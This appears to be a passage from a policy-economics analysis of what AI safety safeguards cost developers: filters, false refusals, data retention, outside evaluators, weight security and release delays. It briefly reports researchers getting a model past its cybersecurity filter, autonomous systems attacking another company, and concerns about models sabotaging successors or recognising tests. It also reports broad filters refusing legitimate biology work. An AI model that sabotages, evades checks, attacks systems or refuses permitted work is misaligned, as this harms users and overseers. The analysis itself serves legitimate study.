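The usual filter, which developers call a classifier, is a small language model that reads what the user asks and what the main model answers, and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. It has to read harmless conversations too, so the developer pays to run it on every request.

Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a pair of filters at Anthropic. One checked requests and the other checked answers for help with making weapons, including chemical and biological ones. The filters cut the share of attempts that got past the model's protections from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, even though the researchers had already switched to building them on a model that needed less computing.

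Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, brought the extra computing down to about 1%. They changed the design in three steps:

- They replaced the two filters with a single one that reads the request and the answer together. It caught more attacks but cost 50% more to run.
- They put a lighter filter in front of it, at about a third of the cost. The light filter reads everything and passes on only the 10% or so of exchanges that look suspicious. It refuses nothing itself, so it can be oversensitive without annoying anyone.
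- They replaced the light filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model produces anyway as it writes. The main model has already done the reading, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes on about 5.5% of exchanges.

Most of the saving comes from using the accurate filter less often. Suppose that filter costs 3 cents for every thousand exchanges and the light filter costs 1 cent. Running the light filter on everything and the accurate one on 10% costs 1.3 cents. With the probe in front, the developer pays only to run the accurate filter on 5.5% of exchanges, which costs about 0.17 cents. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold drop. They also calculated that a probe on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate filter needs about 8 billion.

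| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Exchanges that reach the accurate filter | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate filters for request and answer (2025)** | 100 | All | 0.073% |
| **One filter for both** | 150 | All | 0.038% |
| **Light filter first** | 27.8 | About 10% | 0.036% |
| **Probe first (2026)** | 3.5 | About 5.5% | 0.050% |

Part of the saving came from a newer, more efficient version of the accurate filter, not from the new design. That version cut the filter's cost to a third, and developers can expect more such savings as small models improve. The last step also raised refusals slightly.

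The 1% figure applies to Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. The same filter would take up a bigger share of the cost of running a small one. The figure also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On its later Opus models, Anthropic runs checks for cybersecurity, biology, the development of advanced AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. These checks cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a customer whose AI agent works through thousands of documents gives the filters much more text to check than one who asks short questions.

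OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a fast model decides whether a conversation concerns biology and sends only biology conversations to a more expensive model. If other developers can copy this two-stage design so easily, the computing cost of filtering gives none of them much advantage over the others.

Filtering probably adds little delay for most users. Anthropic's filter checks an answer in batches while the model is still writing it, so users don't have to wait for the full text to be finished. The delay is longer when the filter sends a request to another model, which has to start the answer again.

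### Harmless requests that get blocked

The 2025 filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 conversations, so the true rate could have been quite different. Cunningham and colleagues tested the 2026 design on a month of real traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the 2025 figure. But when they measured the older design again, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third.

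Even a very accurate filter blocks many more harmless people than dangerous ones, because dangerous people are so rare. If 100,000 people each send one request, only one of them wants help with a weapon, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, it blocks about 100 harmless people and, at best, the one dangerous person, so about 99% of the people it blocks are harmless. At a false-refusal rate of 0.38%, the filter would block 380 harmless people for each dangerous one, and at 0.05% it would block 50. A developer would need a rate of 0.001% to block only one harmless person for each dangerous one.

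A safeguard that wrongly blocks a hundred harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops can still be worth using. If each wrongly blocked request costs the user and the company a combined $1, stopping a dangerous request costs $100. Even if only one in a million dangerous requests would have led to an attack, preventing an attack costs $100 million, and a serious biological attack could easily do more damage than that. But the company bears much of the cost of wrongly blocked requests, while most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers.

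Mistakes also fall mainly on certain users. Suppose biology makes up 1% of requests and the filter makes all its mistakes there. If the overall error rate is 0.1%, the filter wrongly blocks one biology question in ten, and a biologist who asks thirty questions a day is blocked about three times a day. The company may therefore lose most of its biologists even though its overall error rate is low. Cunningham and colleagues saw some of this unevenness in their own tests, where the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate filter did.

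### What a broad filter did to Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations, but has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answered them instead.

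At launch, Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. If a session contains 20 requests, 5% of sessions is roughly 0.26% of requests, about five times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues had measured a few months earlier. Fable's filters covered more subjects, and Anthropic had deliberately made the biology filter very broad. The number of harmless requests a filter blocks depends at least as much on how much the company chooses to block as on how good the filter is.

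Outside testers saw higher rates, partly because their tests contain a lot of science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results. Artificial Analysis found that Fable passed about 8% of tasks to the weaker model. Fable refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity.

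Vals AI also scored Fable twice, once letting the weaker model answer the questions Fable refused and once counting every refusal as a failure. The second method lowered Fable's score only from 75.1% to 74.9% on the overall index, but from 93% to 56% on a set of graduate-level science questions, where it fell from second place to 94th. The biology filter makes Fable nearly unusable for a biology laboratory, though a bank could use the model without noticing the filter.

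Passing blocked requests to a weaker model recovers some of the value lost by blocking them. On Agents' Last Exam, tasks that the weaker model took over succeeded 17.6% of the time, compared with 22.8% for tasks that Fable handled alone, though the two sets of tasks may not have been equally hard. Customers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they turn on the option to pass blocked requests to the weaker model.

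In August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. In its tests, the narrower filter sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. It still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable remained unusable for drug development.

Telling users about a safeguard can lead developers to block more legitimate requests. Fable's safeguards against some work on advanced AI were at first invisible to users. After a backlash, Anthropic apologized and made them visible, but warned that this would make them easier to get around. To compensate, it would have to accept more mistaken blocks for a time, according to its statement in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*.

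All these rates are measurements, though some come from Anthropic itself, but the evidence that refusals drove customers away is anecdotal. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Anthropic's coding tool was silently switching models. His complaint shows that the filters affected someone doing legitimate public-health work, but not how common the problem was or whether anyone stopped paying because of it.

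### Paying people to check

Automatic filters still need people to tune them, test them and correct their mistakes. Anthropic spent several weeks narrowing the biology filter by rewriting its rules, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining it. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the 2026 design, or about a year of one person's full-time work. A large developer can easily afford that. Reviewing individual cases costs more because the work grows with the number of customers.

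Suppose Larch handles 10 million requests a day and spends one cent on computing for each, or $36.5 million a year. A filter like the 2025 design would add about $8.7 million a year, and one like the 2026 design about $365,000. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests and correctly blocks the one in 100,000 that is dangerous, it blocks about 10,100 a day. If a reviewer paid $60 an hour takes six minutes to check each one, checking them all would cost $22 million a year. Checking only the one in twenty that users appeal would cost about $1.1 million, which is still three times the cost of the newer filter.

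Larch could save money by reviewing fewer appeals, but then it would learn less about where the filter goes wrong. It could also lower the false-refusal rate, which would leave fewer appeals to review and please customers. A developer with an efficient filter therefore has a good commercial reason to keep making it more precise.

### Keeping customers' data

Some misuse, such as the use of a company's stolen login details, can be detected only by comparing many conversations, so the developer has to store them for a while. Anthropic therefore began storing prompts and answers for 30 days with Fable 5. Business customers who had been able to insist on zero data retention, under which Anthropic stored nothing, could no longer do so on its most capable models.

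Many customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Banks, hospitals and law firms have strict rules about who may hold their clients' information, and Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that such companies had been unable to adopt the models. Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of reasoning, declined to run its official evaluation because it would have had to hand over secret questions. In August, OpenAI announced a system for detecting misuse of its most capable models without keeping customers' prompts and answers, which gave the objectors an alternative.

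Anthropic changed course within three months. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 companies. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software checks it for signs of serious misuse and sends any warning to the customer's staff, who decide what to do.

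The new system moves much of the cost to the customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and has its own employees review the warnings. Regulated companies prefer this because their reviewers already have permission to see confidential material. Anthropic gives up some control, since it now depends on customers to act on warnings about their own staff.

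Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention until the new system was ready. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported in late November that business customers could now keep the data on their own servers. Although the new system keeps most of the original rule's protection, some of the model's largest users were exempt for up to almost three months from a safeguard that Anthropic had called necessary.

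Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the sales that the retention rule cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists the rule among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, and notes that the prospectus discusses the problem. He also mentions a strong rival model from OpenAI, customers' dislike of several Claude models, and a possible seasonal dip. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% that quarter, so any lost sales only slowed its growth. The reports that particular firms stayed away are credible, and Anthropic confirms that many found the rule difficult, but the reports don't include how much those firms would otherwise have spent.

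### Checking who the customer is

A developer can reduce mistaken blocks by learning more about its users. The same request is less likely to be dangerous coming from a vaccine researcher at a known university than from a new account with no history. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous among the general public, but only one in 10 million among verified scientists. A filter that blocks 0.1% of harmless requests would block 100 of them for each dangerous request from the public and 10,000 for each one from the scientists. The developer can sensibly relax the filter for the scientists, even though they ask about more dangerous subjects.

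Anthropic already uses signals about an account's trustworthiness to reduce mistakes. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to several models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic has to verify applicants' identities before they can start work, and some applicants will presumably give up or choose a competitor with fewer checks. But a biologist whom the ordinary filter keeps blocking is already an unlikely customer, so a verification program may well bring in more sales than it loses.

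Willing reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to organizations it has vetted, because of the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Everyone else can buy Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model and more safeguards. Anthropic therefore loses sales mainly to people who want the restricted abilities but don't qualify for access. They could include independent security researchers and small biotechnology companies, who may have good reasons for wanting access but less documentation to support them. Selling two versions is much cheaper than withholding the model from everyone, as a full pause would require.

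### Customers who break the rules

The largest published figure is the revenue Anthropic earned from customers who violate its rules, an estimated 5% to 7% of its total in the first nine months of 2026, according to its prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) gives total revenue for the period as $33.2 billion, so these customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

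The estimate covers money Anthropic received before it limited or closed the accounts, not the amount it will lose. Some of those customers may return under new names, but Anthropic may also discover more violations as its monitoring improves. The estimate also includes people who broke commercial terms but weren't necessarily doing anything dangerous. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company expanded enforcement in August and September and warned investors that this could reduce revenue.

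The lost profit should be smaller than the lost revenue, because Anthropic can use the computing power freed by closing an account to serve someone else. It has at times been so short of capacity that it had to buy expensive short-term supply. If demand falls and its data centres have spare capacity, closing accounts will cost it much more, so its willingness to enforce the rules during a boom is only moderate evidence of what it would do in a slump.

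A developer can also lose a customer by prohibiting a particular use. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a security risk. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court and warned investors that the dispute could make other customers hesitate. Like the banks that left the climate alliance, Anthropic faced official pressure for doing too much.

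### What safeguards earn

A safeguard is most valuable to a developer when it lets the developer sell a model it would otherwise hold back. Anthropic says that without the broad biology filter, Fable's general release would have come weeks or months later. If that is right, the company gave up sales to biologists in exchange for earlier sales to nearly everyone else. It kept losing sales to biologists after the August update, because Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research. A less cautious company might have released the model with a weaker filter and lost nothing. But a developer that takes its own framework seriously should compare selling with a safeguard to not selling yet.

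Business customers also want some protection. Anthropic designed its new monitoring system with help from customers, including representatives of every American bank whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. They were used to watching for misuse by employees and wanted help doing the same for AI agents. Several companies praised the result in Anthropic's announcement, and one said it could now use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it couldn't before. These endorsements are weak evidence of extra sales because they appeared in the seller's own announcement. The system also solved a problem Anthropic's retention rule had created, so some of the business it wins may be business the rule had driven away.

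Customers are most willing to pay for safeguards that protect them. A bank benefits from learning that someone has stolen its login details, but it gains much less from a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon. Segerson identified this problem in her work on food safety. Blocking distillation mainly protects the developer, because a rival that trains on Claude's answers can build a competing product more cheaply. A developer would want that safeguard even without having made a safety promise.

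Safeguards can also prevent expensive incidents. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a weakness in Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and told the White House about it. If so, one gap in a filter took the company's best products off the market, a much bigger penalty than the embarrassment that usually follows a broken promise. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions.

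Other developers could reasonably conclude from the order that they should strengthen their filters, or that they should stay on good terms with the government. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration, which may have treated it more harshly than it would treat a friendlier company. The order also came after a release with unusually strict safeguards.

Lawsuits could add to the cost of an incident. Anthropic told investors that insurers, perhaps even the whole industry, might not be able to cover a catastrophic incident. A company that can't buy insurance has more reason to prevent accidents because it has to pay for them itself, though it can't pay more than it owns.

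### Where competition puts pressure on safeguards

A precise, narrow filter adds about 1% to the computing bill for a large model and blocks one request in 2,000. A developer would save very little by switching it off and would risk a scandal or a government order, so even a company in an intense race has hardly any reason to break a promise to run one.

A few safeguards probably pay for themselves. Detecting stolen accounts helps customers, and blocking distillation helps the developer. Verification programs and weaker backup models recover some of the sales that a strict filter loses. Even a very broad filter can be profitable for a short time if it lets a company release a model months earlier.

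Safeguards reduce sales when they interfere with legitimate customers or turn away paying ones. Such safeguards include wide safety margins in biology and cybersecurity, storing sensitive data on the developer's own servers, limiting the best model to selected buyers, and closing accounts. Only account closures have a published dollar figure, and it doesn't measure the loss. The evidence for the others consists of measured refusal rates and customer testimony.

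A developer under pressure can relax any of these safeguards without removing it. It can narrow the list of blocked subjects, raise the filter's threshold, or make exceptions for large customers. Anthropic narrowed its list in two months and made exceptions for large customers in three. It gave a good reason each time, since the biology filter had become more precise and a substitute for data retention was on the way. But a company that only wanted to win back customers could make the same changes and give the same reasons, and neither company would have broken a promise to have safeguards. A promise about results, such as how long a filter must withstand expert attack, would be harder to weaken if someone outside the company checked those results.

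## What evaluations, outside access and security cost

A filter adds to a developer's costs for as long as the model is on sale. Testing and security also cost money, but much of what the developer gives up for them is time. Outside evaluators also learn things the developer would rather keep from its rivals.

### The price of a test

Question sets cost little beyond the computing because software can mark the answers, but trials with human participants cost more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the report it published with the model, describes a fairly quick trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model's help.

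Testing whether novices could carry out such a plan requires a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus. About 5% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, so the models made no clear difference. The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the results came out the following year, when developers were already selling newer models.

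Developers rarely publish what such trials cost, but we can make a rough estimate for Larch's eight-week study. Sixty volunteers working 20 hours a week at $40 an hour would cost about $380,000. Ten scientists and organisers at $10,000 a week each would add $800,000, and laboratory space and supplies perhaps $300,000, for a total of about $1.5 million. If Larch spends the same again on computing and on researchers who try to draw out the model's full ability, the whole program costs about $3 million.

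A training run costs far more than Larch's tests. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a run large enough to count as "frontier" under several proposed laws cost roughly $100 million in 2023. The tests would add about 3% to that. But in the earlier example, an eight-week delay while rivals carried on cost Larch $25 million, more than eight times the price of the tests.

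Testing AI agents is more expensive because the evaluator has to examine both the model and the software around it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The largest published sum is still small for a big developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, which is less than 1% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. This is a forecast, and it covers much more than testing one model before release.

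### Shorter tests and earlier ones

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had six months. One of them told the newspaper that testing had revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

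Both accounts could be true. Software can run a thousand test questions overnight, but it can't speed up a volunteer's cell cultures, and people may need weeks to discover a use that nobody thought to test for. The report relied on unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how much of its testing OpenAI had automated and how much it had cut.

A developer can shorten the delay without shortening the tests by starting them before training ends. If Larch runs its laboratory study on an unfinished version of the model and needs only two more weeks to check the final one, the delay costs about $6 million instead of $25 million. But the final model may be more capable than the one the volunteers used, so Larch would have to leave a safety margin or repeat some of the work.

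Early testing may also find more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers, such as a model sabotaging its successor, could arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that checks on a finished model couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. Apollo now does early testing, so it has an interest in the argument, but the argument seems right. However, outside evaluators have to work inside the company to test a model during training.

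### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work with that access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

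Anthropic and OpenAI kept different rights in their agreements with outside assessors. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 gives the fullest account of Anthropic's terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Two of OpenAI's assessors have published their terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

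| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team or duration** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| **Access** | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
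| **Redactions** | Anthropic can require them within preset categories, and decides what belongs there | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **Other limits on publishing** | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

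OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most, because early testing is supposed to cover those models. But Transluce will give its full findings to an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers can't hide them from everyone. Evaluators at both companies may say publicly how the restrictions affected their work.

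Critics say OpenAI's program falls well short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that it expects to deepen its own, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work but agreed that OpenAI had not met Altman's pledge.

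The risk of leaks explains some of these limits. A developer that takes weight security seriously has good reason to be careful about whom it lets in, and evaluators work with several competing developers. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because a leak would be damaging and the information rarely bears on risk. It also requires METR to keep the embedded team's work separate from the rest of METR's staff.

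Staff time is a smaller burden. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. 春夏冬 reports that it also answered over 70 questions in two months and supplied 110 pages of extra material for a pilot review by SecureBio, a biosecurity group. If each answer took four hours, 70 answers would have taken one person about seven weeks.

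These reviews take months but don't have to delay a release. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came out in October and November and covered the company's models as of July 15. Reviews on that timetable also can't stop a dangerous release.

Who pays for outside scrutiny can affect its independence. In Gujarat, factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors got flattering reports. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace, but Transluce accepts no other payment from it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments.

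### What the evaluators found and couldn't publish

Developers have withheld more from the public as evaluators have seen more. METR's Lucas Sato listed only minor redactions from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, none of which affected its conclusions. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a month. Redactions removed nothing important from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, except where the report noted otherwise.

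By November, Anthropic had a broader right to redact than the one it had announced in October. It could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

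A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the redactions. Anthropic refused to supply the full text and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

Even with redactions, outside reports can embarrass a company. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. Anthropic had the right to block that review but didn't. The following month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning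 threshold by July.

Findings like these can also raise the probability of a legislative mandate, which Segerson and Miceli call p. METR's report on faster research prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR. Anthropic says it wants a law, so it may not object, but a developer that opposes regulation would have much more to lose from giving outsiders the same access.

Openness can also help developers recruit. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that other companies take an interest when candidates tell them so. This is his own account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators, which came after Anthropic's, though OpenAI has so far delivered a less demanding version.

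### Guarding the weights

A developer can always add more security to guard against a stronger thief. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the think tank RAND, describes five levels of protection. The first should stop amateurs, the second opportunistic professional hackers, and the third crime groups and disloyal employees. The fourth should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth their top-priority operations. RAND thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the fifth level.

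A well-run company would take many of the early security steps anyway. It would keep few copies of the weights, record who opens them, require strong authentication, and pay people to try to break in. Protecting such valuable weights against ordinary criminals probably pays for itself, although the company can't know how many thefts it has prevented.

Other security measures slow down researchers, who inspect and change model weights every day. Work takes longer if only a few people may handle the weights, if someone has to approve code before it runs near them, or if the machines have no internet connection.

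Suppose Larch hires 20 security engineers for $8 million a year. If their rules make projects take 3% longer, a year's work finishes 11 days late. That delay costs about $5 million, using the earlier estimate for a delay that affects only Larch. If the rules make projects take 20% longer, the work finishes 73 days late, and the delay costs about $33 million, four times the engineers' pay. Very strict security slows a company much as a short pause every week would, and it costs the company much less if its rivals have to slow down too.

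For that reason, the choice of who sets the rules affects both security and cost. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, and rated four options for AI:

| | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standards that the government enforces** | High | High | High |
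| **Conditions for selling AI to the government** | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Certification by an industry body** | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| **Self-regulation with government help** | Low | Low | Low |

These are expert judgments, without dollar estimates of the burden. The experts think only government standards are likely to protect model weights against hostile states. Certification appears to provide slightly more security than self-regulation for a similar burden. But the burden is light because developers would shape the requirements. When the chemical industry added outside certification to its self-regulatory code, researchers found no effect on pollution or accidents.

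### Will AI make compliance cheaper?

AI could do much of this work. *Automated Compliance* is about legal rules, but its argument applies equally to voluntary promises. It predicts that AI agents will attack other models to find flaws, run evaluations, handle much of cybersecurity, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. The paper proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the work of complying with it. A developer could attach the same condition to a voluntary promise, but it would have to say who decides when the condition has been met.

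According to the paper, AI agents can't guard a data centre's doors or replace the human participants that some tests need. They also can't shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a required six-month wait before a developer distributes a model's weights.

Automation should therefore reduce staff costs much more than the cost of waiting. Even the savings on staff may be smaller than they look, because more capable models need harder tests. Apollo also warns that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness. If that happens, running more of the same cheap tests won't help much.

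Waiting may come to put a developer further behind. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. If rivals are moving at a similar pace, a developer that stops for an eight-week laboratory trial now falls as far behind as it once would have during a sixteen-week pause.

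## What a lead is worth and what a delay costs

What a developer loses by waiting depends on how much it was earning and how fast that was growing. Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus in October 2026 and added third-quarter results in November. Outsiders know OpenAI's finances mostly from news reports.

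### The money at stake

Anthropic took in $16.956 billion between July and September 2026, up from $11.555 billion the previous quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue, roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, had passed $40 billion by late August (Hammond, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, Financial Times, 2026). At the end of November it was about $50 billion, hardly more than it had been two months earlier (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, Fortune, 2026).

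Anthropic's market value depends far more on future sales than on present ones. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, in November, AP reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 26 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate.

A delay costs a developer much less if its customers wait than if they switch to a rival. If everything Anthropic will ever earn arrived a month late, the company would be worth about 0.9% less, or $16 billion, to an investor who wants a 12% annual return. If it permanently lost 5% of its future profits to a rival, it would be worth about $88 billion less.

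Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing. Spread evenly over twenty years, that would be about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on a lot more growth.

### Why falling behind costs more than lost sales

Customers can leave quickly. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills, tracks what tens of thousands of American businesses spend on AI. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of Ramp customers that used Anthropic or OpenAI in the spring of 2026 used both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. Ramp's economist, Kharazian, estimates in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two developers' revenue, so losing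 a few large accounts could hurt more than losing thousands of small ones.

A developer that loses a customer also loses any growth in that customer's spending. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much. If one of them had left for a rival early in that year, most of its later spending would have gone to the rival.

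A developer that pauses still has to pay for the data centres it has reserved, and it may not find another use for all of them. Anthropic told investors, in a passage that Gan cites, that leased or dedicated infrastructure might turn out to suit its needs poorly. But Anthropic could give up some of the expensive short-term computing on which it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That would cover two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate with no revenue, so a delay of a month or two wouldn't threaten its survival.

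Investors would find it hard to replace Anthropic's directors over a pause. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. Shareholders can still sell, which would make raising money more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares. Hammond adds that developers need breakthroughs to attract the best researchers. Nobody has published an estimate of what losing investors or researchers over a pause would cost.

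The most uncertain cost comes from using AI to do AI research. Nolan reported in October that Anthropic's models write much of the company's code and do a growing share of its research. In November, Anthropic told investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

Suppose Alder follows the same path as Larch, one month behind. While each gains one step of capability a month, Alder's model is one step worse. Once AI assistance has raised the pace to four steps a month, Alder is still a month behind, but its model is four steps worse, and customers are much more likely to notice. The gap in time grows only if Larch has some further advantage, such as more money for computing. It shrinks if Alder can copy what Larch publishes or sells.

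A developer that stops training loses both sales and the advantage of using a new model in its own research. If it only holds back the release, it still loses sales, but it can usually use the model internally and so keeps most of the research advantage.

### Two delays in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the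 time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Fable went back on sale on July 1, after nineteen days.

According to Hammond, revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the restrictions, and then recovered. Annualized revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, an average of about 18% a month.

We can roughly estimate the lost sales, because Fable later settled at about 11% of business spending on Anthropic's products. At a sales rate halfway between May's and July's, Anthropic would take in about $2.9 billion in nineteen days, and 11% of that is $320 million. That is about 7% of a month's sales, enough to slow growth noticeably in June. The real loss may have been smaller, since many customers could use an older Claude model while they waited. It would be larger if the uncertainty drove some of them away.

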